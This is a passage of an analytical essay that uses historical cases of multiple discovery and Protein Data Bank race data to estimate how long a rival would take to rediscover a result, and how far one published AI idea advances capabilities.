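# Gaps between independent discoveries and how far one AI idea can advance the field

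## Independent discovery and the time between two discoverers

Scientists and inventors often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection. Sociologists have collected such cases since the early twentieth century, mostly to argue about whether science depends on a few exceptional people or whether discoveries happen once the surrounding knowledge is in place.

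These old cases now have a practical use in AI research. When a team publishes an idea that makes AI systems more capable, we can ask how much later someone else would have published it, and whether the field is ahead by that much. Nobody can rerun history without the team, so the dates of past independent discoveries are the natural evidence. They are also easy to misread, usually because people confuse quantities that need separate names.

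The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), used *multiple* for a discovery that two or more people make independently, whether almost at once or years apart, so long as the later one does not know of the earlier. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known discoverer. Merton thought singletons were the odd cases, and he hypothesized, in a 1961 passage included in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". The historian John Hedley Brooke gives one of Merton's reasons, which is that scientists worry so much about priority that rivals must have been close behind, so a singleton is a multiple that somebody forestalled. But the worry shows only that scientists believed they had rivals, and they may have been wrong.

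The *gap* is the recorded time between two independent discoveries of the same thing. Anyone with the right documents can look it up. The *wait* is the time until someone else would have made the discovery if the first discoverer had not. Nobody can observe a wait directly, because the first discoverer did make the discovery. A singleton, a discovery made only once, has no gap but still has a wait, which could be two months or forty years.

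The *window* connects the gap to the wait. It is the time between finishing a discovery and making it public, during which a rival can still discover it independently. Publication usually closes the window. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that the people capable of rediscovering something are also the most likely to hear about it, and they then work on something else because most of the credit goes to whoever was first. So if the teams in some field publish within a year of finishing, nearly all the gaps in that field's records will be shorter than a year, whether the typical wait is three months or thirty years. When a discoverer never publishes, the window stays open. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown at his death, and other scientists made them again.

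The last term is the *advance*, the number of months by which one early result puts a field ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The question about the AI team is about the advance, which equals the wait only under conditions that often don't hold.

### Darwin and Wallace

The most famous multiple, the discovery of natural selection, shows how much a gap depends on which dates one compares. Darwin's dates come mainly from *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (Darwin, 1958), which he wrote in 1876. He recalled reading Thomas Malthus on population in October 1838 and seeing at once that, in a struggle for existence, favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. He was so anxious to avoid prejudice that he wrote nothing down at first. In June 1842 he wrote a 35-page abstract in pencil, and in the summer of 1844 he enlarged it to 230 pages. He then put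 it aside and spent eight years studying barnacles.

Wallace was collecting natural history specimens in the Malay Archipelago when the same idea came to him in February 1858. He wrote it up in about 4,200 words and posted it to Darwin, who received it on 18 June. The same day, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that he "never saw a more striking coincidence" and that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of the 1842 sketch if he had had it in front of him. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker sent extracts from Darwin's manuscripts, together with Wallace's essay, to the Linnean Society, a natural history society in London, whose secretary read them to a meeting on 1 July.

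| Date compared | Darwin | Wallace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception of the idea | October 1838 | February 1858 | 19 years 4 months |
| First written sketch | June 1842 | February 1858 | 15 years 8 months |
| Full essay | Summer 1844 | February 1858 | about 13½ years |
| Publication | 1 July 1858 | 1 July 1858 | none |

Even in this case, the sources differ on when Darwin sketched his theory. Lyell and Hooker's covering letter and the Linnean Society's record of the meeting both give 1839, but Darwin gave 1842. (1839 is roughly when Darwin thought he had the theory clear in his head.) A compiler who trusted the printed paper would add about three years to the gap between the two written versions.

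Completion is harder to date than conception or publication. Darwin admitted that in 1844 he had overlooked "one problem of great importance", which was why the descendants of one stock grow more and more unlike each other. The solution came to him long after he moved to the village of Down in 1842. If the theory was incomplete without it, Darwin finished some years after 1844, and the gap measured by completion shrinks by an amount nobody can determine exactly. That gap is still at least about five months, because he included the solution in a summary he sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857.

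Lyell and Hooker told the Society that Darwin and Wallace had reached the theory "independently and unknown to one another". That is a fair description of how they reached the idea, but the two men had been corresponding, and Wallace knew by January 1858 that Darwin was preparing a large work on species. Wallace did not know the mechanism, and Darwin wrote to Lyell on 25 June 1858 that he did not believe Wallace had taken anything from their letters.

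Several writers have accused Darwin of receiving Wallace's essay early and keeping it for two weeks while he improved his own theory. Wallace sent a letter to Frederick Bates by the March steamer, and it reached Leicester on 3 June, so they reasoned that Darwin should have had the essay by then if it travelled on the same boat. In *A new theory to explain the receipt of Wallace's Ternate Essay*, van Wyhe and Rookmaaker (2012) answer that Wallace was replying to a letter from Darwin that only arrived on that steamer, and that in his surviving correspondence from the island he never replied by the same boat that brought a letter. He would have had to use the next one, around 5 April. They traced the mail through ten stages, from Ternate by way of Singapore, Ceylon and Egypt, to Darwin's house on 18 June, 75 days later. The covering letter and manuscript are both lost, so their account still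 rests partly on Wallace's habits, but it fits the shipping records well. The dispute matters little for the gap between the two discoveries, because Darwin had already set out the idea in his 1844 essay, which Hooker had read more than a decade before 1858.

The publication gap of zero doesn't measure how close together Darwin and Wallace would have published if they had worked in isolation. They published on the same day because Wallace had written to Darwin and two friends then arranged it. Darwin had not intended to publish a sketch, and on 26 June he wrote to Lyell again, worried that he was "induced to publish from privately knowing that Wallace is in the field". He had been writing a much longer book since 1856 and had got through half of it in about two years. At that pace it would have appeared around 1860.

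If Darwin had published his essay in 1844, Wallace would very probably have read it and had no reason to discover natural selection in 1858. Historians would list natural selection as a singleton, with no gap to count. The wait without Darwin's essay would still have been about thirteen and a half years, if Wallace was the next person in line. We can put a figure on it only because Darwin kept the idea private, apart from a few confidants, for almost twenty years.

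It is doubtful that anyone besides Wallace was close to discovering natural selection. Some people explained the success of *On the Origin of Species* by saying that the subject was "in the air". Darwin did not think this strictly true, because he had sounded out a good many naturalists and never met one who seemed to doubt that species were permanent. He did grant that naturalists already had the facts in their minds, ready for a theory to arrange them. Brooke describes Darwin and Wallace as a photo-finish, which fits when they published, but Darwin had the idea nineteen years before Wallace.

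The time between two people conceiving the same idea is some evidence of how rare the idea is. Its effect on a field, however, depends only on when it becomes public, because nobody else can use an idea that is kept private. Darwin conceived of natural selection two decades before Wallace, but his half of their joint paper brought the idea itself to the public very little sooner. If Darwin had died in June 1858, Wallace's essay could still have made the idea public within months, provided that someone sent it to a journal.

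### Independent arrival, matching and copying

A second team can reach a result in three ways, but only independent discovery directly measures the time between two discoverers. An *independent discovery* is one made by a team that didn't know anyone else had succeeded, so its date shows when a second team reached the result without help.

A team that *matches* a result knows that it exists but not how the first team got it. In AI this happens whenever a laboratory announces a new ability but keeps the method secret. The time a rival then needs to match it is the *follower gap*. This gap tends to be shorter than the wait because the rival already knows the result is possible, which often takes the most work to find out, and may have hints about where to look. The rival can also commit people and money with little fear that the problem has no solution. The gap can be longer than the wait,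 though, if the rival loses interest once another team has the credit or lacks the computing power to repeat the work, so it is not a safe lower limit on the wait.

The time between a paper's publication and the first copies of its method depends on how fast people read, trust and implement other people's work, so it gives almost no information about when they would have thought of the method themselves.

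Real data mix independent invention with imitation. When a patent office rejects an application because an earlier patent covers the same ground, the applicant may have invented the thing independently, or may have read the earlier patent and not changed it enough. Clancy raises this problem with using such rejections to count reinvention. The dates don't distinguish the two cases, and only independent invention bears on the time between two discoverers.

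### From a recorded gap to an advance

Getting from dates in an archive to a claim about a field takes several inferences, each resting on the one before.

1. Record the gap between two independent discoverers. The dates may belong to different stages of the work, or the second discoverer may have heard more than the documents reveal.
2. Correct for the missing cases. Gaps longer than the window mostly never enter the data, which leaves a *truncated sample*, and any correction has to assume something about the part that nobody can see.
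3. Estimate the wait for the particular idea. The idea in hand may have had far fewer people looking for it than the ideas in the sample.
4. Convert the wait into an advance. The field may ignore the idea, may lack what it needs to use it, or may have another route to the same end.

A rough calculation by Clancy shows that the gap between two discoverers can be short even when the wait for someone else to make an abandoned discovery would be long. Surveys and records of scientific projects suggest that rivals *scoop* scientists, meaning that they publish the same result first, on about 2 to 3% of projects. Suppose a team drops a one-year project, and the chance of someone else publishing the result, called the *rediscovery rate*, stays at 2 to 3% a year. The probability that nobody has published after twenty years is then 0.98 or 0.97 to the twentieth power, which is 67% or 54%. The chance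 of a second discovery would take between 23 and 34 years to reach one half. Yet each recorded case of scooping in such a field would involve two teams working at about the same time, and the gap between them would be short.

Clancy doubts that the rate of rediscovery is constant over time and the same for every idea. It may rise as knowledge fills in around an idea, or fall as the field moves on, and it surely differs between ideas, since promising problems attract more people. At 10% a year, the chance that an idea is still missing after twenty years drops to 12%, and an even chance of rediscovery comes after six or seven years. Merton recognized in 1963 that we know which scientists made a given discovery but usually not how many others were trying. We can therefore conclude from a multiple discovery that a second discovery was possible, but not how much effort made it likely.

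Darwin's case also illustrates one way the last inference fails. He recalled that the joint papers of July 1858 "excited very little attention", and that in the only published notice he could remember, a Dublin professor judged everything new in them false and everything true old. Interest came with the *Origin* in November 1859, whose first printing of 1,250 copies sold out on the day of publication. By then the idea had been public for sixteen months and had hardly affected biology. Merton argued that published findings commonly go unnoticed and enter the science only when somebody finds them again. On this view the second discoverer's work is not wasted, because two announcements are more likely to be noticed than one. This view also implies that an idea can be published years before anyone else would have found it and still not advance the field.

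### Why safety researchers ask

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from AI safety researchers who find that their results could also make AI more powerful. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asks how far findings in the field can raise capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design that drew on interpretability findings. The case study does not claim that the design was a key milestone, but treats it as a sign that understanding systems better also leads to better systems, and presents such side effects as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability work. One reader disagreed with the conclusion of *Differential acceleration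 of alignment relevant capabilities*, another post in this debate, but accepted that the side effects are not zero.

People often defend publishing a result by saying that someone else would have found it anyway. That alone does little to justify publishing, because it matters how long the rediscovery would have taken. Bringing a capability forward by three years is very different from bringing it forward by three weeks. The same reasoning also reduces the benefit of publishing. If another group would have found the paper's safety insight next month, publishing it now gains at most a month of safety work.

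The important thing is therefore how the two waits compare, and they can differ a great deal even within a single paper. If many engineers are looking for a particular efficiency gain while only a few people study the inner workings of networks, the gain probably has a short wait and the insight a long one, which favours publishing. The harder case is a capability use that nobody was looking for. Clancy argues that ideas whose importance shows only in retrospect have the fewest back-up discoverers, because so few people are trying to find them. If a safety team stumbles on such a use, the wait before someone else finds it may be very long.

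## Historical lists of simultaneous discoveries

People who expect a second discoverer to appear soon usually have the famous lists of simultaneous discoveries in mind. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first long one in 1922, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, as evidence for their view that inventions grow out of existing knowledge and depend rather little on who happens to be alive.

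Ogburn and Thomas's list has 148 entries, from the three-body problem in astronomy to the petrol engine in cars. They collected the entries from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention, following the usual account where historians disagreed. They did not try to settle who came first, but put a question mark after doubtful dates and wrote "claimed by" after the names of disputed inventions such as the telescope and the steamboat. Their main difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. Kant and Laplace share an entry for the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed out of a cloud of gas, although Laplace gave far more scientific detail. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's work of 1571 and Harvey's of 1616 seemed too different.

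The entries give names and years, so the gaps are calculated by subtraction. The table uses every eighteenth entry, eight in all, to avoid selecting favorable cases. Where Ogburn and Thomas give a range of years for someone, the calculation uses the first year.

| Entry | Discovery | Dates in the list | First to second discoverer | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Decimal point | Bürgi 1592, Pitiscus 1608–12, Kepler 1616, Napier 1616–17 | 16 years | 24 years |
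| 36 | Method of indivisibles (a forerunner of integration) | Cavalieri 1635, Roberval 1640? | 5 years | 5 years |
| 54 | Periodic law | Three chemists 1864 (ordering the elements), two chemists 1869 (periodicity) | none | none |
| 72 | Photography | Daguerre and Niépce 1839, Talbot 1839 | none | none |
| 90 | Principle of hydrostatics | Archimedes (no date), Stevin 1608 | over 1,800 years | over 1,800 years |
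| 108 | Self-exciting dynamo | Wilde 1863–7, Ladd 1866, four others 1866–7 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 126 | Cells as the basis of animal and plant tissue | Seven people, all 1839 | none | none |
| 144 | Typewriter | Beach 1847–56, Wheatstone 1855–60, Sholes? 1875 | 8 years | 28 years |

The gap for the periodic law depends on how the discovery is defined. Ogburn and Thomas split it into two discoveries, neither of which has a gap, but counting it as one gives a gap of five years, from 1864 to 1869.

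Twenty of the 148 entries, Archimedes among them, lack two usable dates. The other 128 spread out as follows.

| Years between the first two discoverers | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 48 | 38% |
| 1 | 10 | 8% |
| 2–4 | 21 | 16% |
| 5–9 | 15 | 12% |
| 10–19 | 19 | 15% |
| 20–49 | 9 | 7% |
| 50 or more | 6 | 5% |

The median gap in this list is three years, but the mean is almost ten. The six longest gaps account for more than 40% of the total years. The longest is 147 years, between Briggs's and Flower's discoveries of a way to calculate logarithms.

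### How far to trust the dates

Some of the dates are wrong. Ogburn and Thomas date Lorenz Oken's discovery that the skull consists of modified vertebrae to 1776, three years before he was born, and Humphry Davy's contribution to solving the problem of respiration to 1777, the year before he was born. They date Kekulé's and Couper's work on chemical structure to 1888, thirty years late. They give "1780–91?" as the date for both Porta's and Pictet's discovery of the apparent reflection of cold by a curved mirror. Giambattista della Porta died in 1615, so the calculation above counts two observations made some two hundred years apart as simultaneous.

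Natural selection also counts as simultaneous, because Ogburn and Thomas give 1858, the year of the joint publication, for both Darwin and Wallace.

The list also mixes real multiples with follower gaps, in which the later person already knew something of the earlier discovery. Hennig Brand made phosphorus in 1669 and kept the method secret, but Johann Kunckel and Robert Boyle had both heard of the substance and had some hint of its source before they made it. Galileo built a telescope in 1609 after hearing reports of a Dutch one.

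Ogburn and Thomas remarked that most cases with widely different dates have special explanations, and they gave phosphorus and Mendel as examples. Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, almost nobody noticed, and three botanists reached them again in 1900. The gap is 35 years between Mendel and the botanists, and zero among the botanists. The 35 years mostly measure how long biologists ignored a published paper. This is also one of the few cases in which publication did not prevent a later independent discovery, so a long gap could be observed.

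### Whether the gaps have shrunk

The gaps in the 1922 list get shorter from century to century.

| Date of first discovery | Entries | Median gap | Gaps of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 6 | 15 years | 5 |
| 1600s | 20 | 5½ years | 8 |
| 1700s | 26 | 3 years | 10 |
| 1800s | 76 | 1 year | 11 |

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner (1983) explained multiples mainly by how fast news of discoveries travels. When it travels slowly, people keep working on a problem that somebody has already solved, and some solve it again years later. When it travels fast, they stop, and the only multiples left are those whose discoverers finished at nearly the same time. If they are right, better communication should shorten the gaps, which is consistent with the table.

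The recorded gaps could have shortened even if the wait for a second discovery did not, because faster publication leaves less time for anyone to make that discovery independently and so keeps long gaps out of the record. The number of scientists also grew enormously over these centuries, and more people working on a problem would shorten the wait itself. Both changes shorten the recorded gaps and happened at about the same time, so dates alone cannot separate their effects.

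The 1922 cut-off explains little of the fall. It could have shortened the later gaps, since a discovery of 1880 had only 42 years in which to be rediscovered, while one of 1630 had almost three centuries. But if we drop every gap longer than 25 years, the medians are 14, 5, 1 and ½ years, which is much the same fall.

### Merton's and Simonton's lists

Merton's list, published in 1961, has 264 cases from about 1600 to 1950, which he and Elinor Barber studied more closely than Ogburn and Thomas had studied theirs. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within one year of each other, in nearly another fifth within two, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart. In Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list, counting from the first discoverer to the last, a third are also ten or more years apart, but 43% fall within one year. Merton's share within one year may be smaller because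 his dates are better, since a closer look at a supposed tie often shows that one discoverer was earlier, as it did with Darwin and Wallace.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Simonton describes an analysis he published in 1979 of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. The list later grew to over 600 multiples. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, report 1,434 multiples, which they describe as the product of a decade of manual searching. This figure may count discoverers instead of multiples. Simonton's 579 multiples have about 2.3 discoverers each, and at that rate a list of a little over 600 multiples would contain about 1,430 discoverers. If so, the largest hand-made list contains less than half as many multiples as reported.

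Sorted by the number of independent discoverers, the lists look like this.

| Discoverers | Ogburn and Thomas (1922) | Merton (1961) | Simonton (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 179 | 449 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 | 104 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 264 | 579 |

Doublets, discoveries with exactly two discoverers, make up 61% of the 1922 list and 78% of Simonton's. The difference matters because scholars have used the distribution of discoverers per discovery in these lists to estimate how many discoveries nobody makes.

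### Multiples as the product of chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several men reach for some apples, and no one reaches for others. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide, gives the expected number of apples chosen by no one, by one man, by two, and so on. If possible discoveries receive an average of λ successful attempts each, the share that receives exactly k is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!.

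If λ is 1, then out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 368 would have no discoverer, 368 would have one, 184 two, 61 three, 15 four and about 4 five or more. Merton's list has 179 cases with two discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four and 17 with five or more. The total of 1,000 is arbitrary, so only the proportions can be compared. They agree well for two to four discoverers but badly for five or more.

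In 1978, Simonton found that a Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in both Merton's list and the 1922 one. A chance process that gives some ideas two discoverers must leave other ideas with none, which Simonton calls *nulltons*. He put their share at over one third, which would make them more common than multiples, and concluded that scientific progress is to a large extent indeterminate. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton had instead taken multiples as a sign that discoveries are close to inevitable.

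The estimate of nulltons is much less reliable than the fit. The lists contain neither nulltons nor singletons, so both have to be inferred from cases with two or more discoverers. Fitting a Poisson distribution to those cases gives an average λ of about 1.65 for the 1922 list, 1.4 for Merton's and 0.75 for Simonton's. These values imply nullton shares of 19%, 25% and 47%, respectively. Simonton suspected that historians miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the true λ is lower than the estimates from the older lists, and the higher nullton shares are closer to the truth.

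Brannigan and Wanner doubted that chance alone explained simultaneous discoveries. They preferred a *contagious* Poisson model, in which each discovery changes the probability of another. They took the contagion to be negative, because people who hear of a success stop trying. Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson model is the contagious one with the contagion set to zero, and that the fitted contagion was so small that the two models made almost the same predictions. He also found that in three lists (his own, Merton's and the one from 1922), one discovery seemed to make another slightly more likely, which is the opposite of what the communication theory requires.

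That is a good objection to Brannigan and Wanner's model, but it does not show that communication is unimportant. The effect would also be positive if some ideas attract more people than others, because an idea that already has one discoverer is then more likely to be a popular one. This could hide a real tendency for news of a discovery to discourage rivals. Simonton himself described a contagious model as one in which the communication restriction brings about approximate simultaneity, and this is how publication ends the period in which others can make the same discovery independently.

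In 1986 Simonton published six computer simulations of multiple discovery. They all started from the same random mechanism, to which he added complications: ideas could run out, scientists could hear of one another's successes and failures, and some ideas could be easier than others. The simulations produced the same distribution of discoverers per multiple but different numbers of nulltons, the ideas that nobody finds. We therefore cannot infer the number of nulltons from a list of multiples, however long and accurate. If the counts fit equally well whether few or many ideas are never found, they also cannot show how long the average idea would have gone undiscovered without its discoverer.

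### The long tail and the citation test

Li and colleagues compared four datasets: Merton's 264 cases, the 1,434 they attribute to Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank (an archive of protein structures) and 624 from citation records. In all four, cases with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. In Merton's column above, eleven cases have six or more discoverers, while the best-fitting Poisson distribution predicts about two.

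We would expect a long tail if far more people pursue some ideas than others. This also affects the estimate of nulltons. If every idea gets 0.8 successful attempts on average, 45% go undiscovered. If instead half the ideas average 0.1 attempts and the other half 1.5, the overall average is still 0.8, but 56% go undiscovered. The share rises because repeat discoveries of popular ideas don't make up for the neglected ideas that nobody discovers. Li and colleagues treat the long tail as a correction to Merton's mathematics that doesn't undermine the claim of inevitability, but unequal attention makes that claim harder to believe for neglected ideas.

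Their fourth dataset depends on a new test of what counts as the same discovery. The test starts from the disruption index, or D-index, which sorts later papers into those that cite a given paper but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite only its references (N_k). The index is (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k). If 80 papers cite the paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 100 cite only the references, D is (80 − 20) / 200, or 0.3. A high score means later writers cite the paper instead of the work it was built on.

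Li and colleagues argue that a paper competes mostly with the most cited of its references, which on average receives about 40% of all citations to those references. They therefore count two papers that displace the same older paper as a multiple, reasoning that both have done the same job. They applied this to 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and used the language model Llama 3.1 to identify the multiples among them. In one of their examples, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA and a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced an incorrect triple-helix model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey.

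As evidence that the displacement happens within one topic, they report that in the top 2% of papers by D-index, the paper and its most cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs. Random pairs are a weak comparison because nearly all papers mostly cite work in their own field. A better comparison would have been ordinary papers and their most cited references. The 292 labels are also broad, so two unrelated papers can both be labeled "Molecular Biology".

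The test can search 40 million articles, more than any historian could read, and find papers that built on the same older paper, or root, and replaced it. It doesn't establish that the papers contain the same result, since two quite different improvements can make the same root obsolete. It also doesn't establish that the teams worked independently. Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory, and Franklin and Gosling's paper, published alongside theirs in the same issue of *Nature*, mentions the Watson and Crick model. Li and colleagues also compare only how many papers share a root, with no limit on the time between them, so their results don't include the gaps between discoveries.

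Their conclusion that breakthroughs come as multiples also has a simpler problem. If the 624 multiples have three papers each, they account for about 1,900 of the 12,564 papers, or 15%, and the other 85% would be singletons by the same test.

### What counts as the same discovery

Critics questioned whether the listed discoveries were really the same before the citation data existed. The economist Jacob Schmookler (1966) objected that the compilers had confused a kind of invention with a particular invention. Beach, Wheatstone and Sholes all invented typewriters, for example, but they built different machines. Edward Constant (1978), a historian of technology, made a similar point about steam turbines. Several engineers developed them within a few years of one another, but the designs used steam in different ways and suited different purposes. The economist Don Patinkin (1983) proposed a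 stricter rule, that a person has made a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of that person's work, so a passing remark that later readers recognise as important does not count. He used this rule to reject most of the claim that other economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's general theory of employment. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia article, also reports that some critics find that certain cases fit the label much more easily than others.

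One reply is that the scientists involved usually had no doubt that they had made the same discovery. Merton observed that few of them stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery, and their fierce priority disputes would make little sense if each side thought the other had found something else. This argument is convincing for mathematical theorems and chemical elements, but less so for machines, because rivals had patents and money at stake and so had a reason to exaggerate the similarity.

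How strict the definition should be depends on why the gap is being measured. A historian asking whether two people had the same idea needs Patinkin's rule or something like it. A looser standard is better for estimating how far one result advances a field, because the field mostly needs something that does the job. If Charles Parsons had never built a steam turbine, another engineer's different design might have driven the generators nearly as well, and the delay would have been the time until that design was ready. Requiring an exact replacement would overestimate this delay, and accepting almost any later improvement would underestimate it.

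### The cases that never reached a list

Ogburn and Thomas compiled their list from what historians had thought worth recording, and historians record coincidences because they are striking. As Clancy says, such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but they do not show how common this is, since the compilers never surveyed ideas in general. The selection probably also favours short gaps, because a tie within the same month makes a better story than two papers nine years apart in different countries. A long gap can still become famous if the neglect is dramatic enough, as it was with Mendel.

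Merton thought the error went the other way, and that the published cases were a small part of the total. He thought scientists and historians were reluctant to look closely at multiples because scientists are expected to be modest but badly want to be first. His rule of thumb was that a biography describing its subject as indifferent to priority will probably mention a priority dispute within a few pages. Merton may well be right that many multiples are missing. Counting them would raise the total but reveal little about the gaps between independent discoveries, and it would not correct for the singletons that compilers had no reason to collect.

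The lists also leave out people who tried and failed, as Merton admitted. This led him to warn that if officials funded only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked inevitable when many were trying could become "anything but inevitable".

Merton also argued that if a great scientist's discoveries had stayed unknown, other people would eventually have made them again, but it would have taken many people, each making a few. So if Newton had a rival for one of his results, that is not evidence that he had rivals for the others.

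If two people made a discovery in the same year, Ogburn and Thomas would have listed it with two names and the same date, whether two people or two hundred were working on the problem. Losing one of the discoverers would hardly have delayed the discovery if two hundred were working on it, but if only those two were, the loss would have halved the effort, and the next discoverer might have taken many years to appear.

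## Gaps between rival teams and twin papers

The records of structural biology show more fully than any historian's list how many rivals were close behind a discoverer. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and since the late 1990s most journals have required them to put each finished shape into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before the paper appears. The archive therefore holds almost every finished project, including those of teams that lost a race and never published. For *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) searched it for teams that had solved the same protein at the same time.

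Proteins also leave little room for dispute over what counts as the same discovery. Two teams working on the same known protein are looking for one correct structure, and 91% of the structures come from the same method, X-ray crystallography. The archive groups proteins by how much of their amino-acid sequence they share. Hill and Stein count two projects as the same discovery if the sequences are at least 50% alike, and their main results hardly changed when they required the sequences to be identical.

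### Deposit, release and the definition of a race

Each project in the archive has two important dates. On the *deposit date*, the team uploads its finished structure, usually at about the time it submits a paper. The archive then hides the structure, so other users cannot see it or learn that a deposit exists, and journal reviewers get only a receipt. On the *release date*, the archive makes the structure public, normally when the paper comes out, which is usually two to six months after deposit. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. The archive therefore has a record of the time from deposit to release for every project, which hardly any other field can offer.

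Hill and Stein (2024) say that team A scoops team B if the archive releases A's structure of a protein before B's but after B has deposited its own. B had therefore finished before it could see A's structure. Team A must also be the first to release a structure of that protein, and Hill and Stein explain in the online appendix that they discard any later deposit that shares an author's name with A's.

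Their example of the rule is a race that ended in 2013 between teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both working on the enzyme cytochrome P450cam bound to a partner protein.

| Stage | Leiden | Irvine | Team ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray data | 3 February 2012 | 14 September 2012 | Leiden, by 7 months |
| Deposit | 3 April 2013 | 27 March 2013 | Irvine, by 1 week |
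| Release | 21 August 2013 | 19 June 2013 | Irvine, by 2 months |

Leiden had its data seven months before Irvine, but it finished a week after Irvine and lost the race by two months. As with Darwin and Wallace, the size of the gap depends on which dates one compares, and in this case so does which team came first.

Leiden finished its structure seven days after Irvine, but the structure was released 63 days after Irvine's, so the release dates alone make Leiden look much further behind than it was. Irvine's structure was released 84 days after it was finished, and Leiden's after 140 days. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team learned of the rival paper while theirs was under review, and added that Irvine's result was "essentially identical with ours".

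### How many projects have a rival

From 1999 to 2017 the archive received 67,297 projects that Hill and Stein could use. About 5% of them (3,279) took part in 1,611 races. The races had 1,668 losers, so rivals scooped about 2.5% of all projects at this late stage. Nearly every race had exactly two teams, since there were only 57 more losers than winners.

The 5% is low partly because many projects concern proteins whose shape is already public, so there is no race left to win. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), kept only the first structure of each protein and found that about 7% of those were in a race. For the other 93%, the apparent singletons, we know only that no second team finished during the few months when the first structure was hidden.

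Structural biologists think they have far more rivals than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them how likely a rival was to scoop a newly finished project before publication. The average answer was 27%, while the archive's figure is about 3%. The question described a very promising project, so the answers should be compared with the rate for the best projects. In Hill and Stein's 2023 draft of *Scooped!*, that rate is 8%, still less than a third of what the scientists estimated. Some of the difference may come from papers that overlap in ways the archive's protein groups don't capture. Also, only 9% of the scientists invited answered the survey, perhaps the more anxious ones. Even so, the survey is evidence against Merton's argument that scientists would not worry so much about priority unless rivals were close behind.

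### The length of the gaps

In these races the loser's structure came out 0.36 years after the winner's on average, a little over four months. Hill and Stein also split the races by gap into three equal groups, whose average gaps are about one month, three to four months and eight months. The definition of a race excluded long gaps, so these averages don't show that a rival in this field is typically four months behind.

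Write D for a deposit date and R for a release date, with W for the winner and L for the loser. A race requires

D_L < R_W < R_L,

and therefore

R_L − R_W < R_L − D_L.

The left side of the second line is the gap, which can never be longer than the right side, the time the loser's structure spent hidden. In the 2023 draft, structures stay hidden for an average of 6.5 months, with a median of 5.1, and the archive forces their release after about a year. The gap between the two *finishing* dates is also limited. If the winner deposited first, the loser must have deposited before the winner's release, so the finishing gap is shorter than the time the winner's structure spent hidden.

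If the Leiden team had needed another twelve weeks, it would have deposited after Irvine's release, and the two projects would no longer count as a race, even though the Leiden scientists would have done the same work up to that point. The data would then leave out the gap between the teams instead of recording a somewhat longer one. For the same reason, the data would leave out a team that was three years behind or one that dropped its plans after reading Irvine's paper.

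Hill and Stein also removed the shortest gaps. They dropped races with releases less than two weeks apart, partly because the archive releases structures only once a week, so the order of such close releases means little. They also dropped pairs that a journal had printed as companion papers in one issue, as *Nature* did with the DNA papers of 1953. These choices make sense for measuring how much losing a race hurts a scientist, which requires a clear winner, but they mean that the four-month average describes only gaps between two weeks and about a year.

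The dates inside that range are also less exact than they look. About 15% of the losers never published, and the archive's one-year rule may have set their release dates, so some of the longest gaps probably reflect the rule rather than the pace of work. Among the deposits for which Hill and Stein could find journal dates, about half were released within two weeks of publication. In the 99 races where they had publication dates for both teams, the team that released first also published first in 83%.

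### Whether the losers worked independently

Every losing team in these races had finished its structure before the winner's became public, so its discovery was independent in that sense, but its paper often wasn't. A third of the losing papers cite the winning one. The share was under 14% when the gap was less than a month and 64% when it was more than eight months. A team that lost by eight months had plenty of time to read the winner's paper and rewrite its own, and a referee would probably have insisted on it.

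A team that publishes second can cite the first paper without having copied it, as Leiden did with Irvine's. But we know that Leiden worked independently only because the archive recorded its deposit. In a field without such an archive, we would see two papers two months apart, the later one citing the earlier, and couldn't tell whether the second team had already been working on the idea or had quickly followed the first. We would learn the most about the wait from long gaps, but those are also where publication dates give the least assurance that the second team worked alone.

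Despite secrecy in the archive, a team may hear at a conference that a rival has good crystals, and hurry. But in Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them, so most teams that lost a race probably had little warning.

### Teams that had not yet finished

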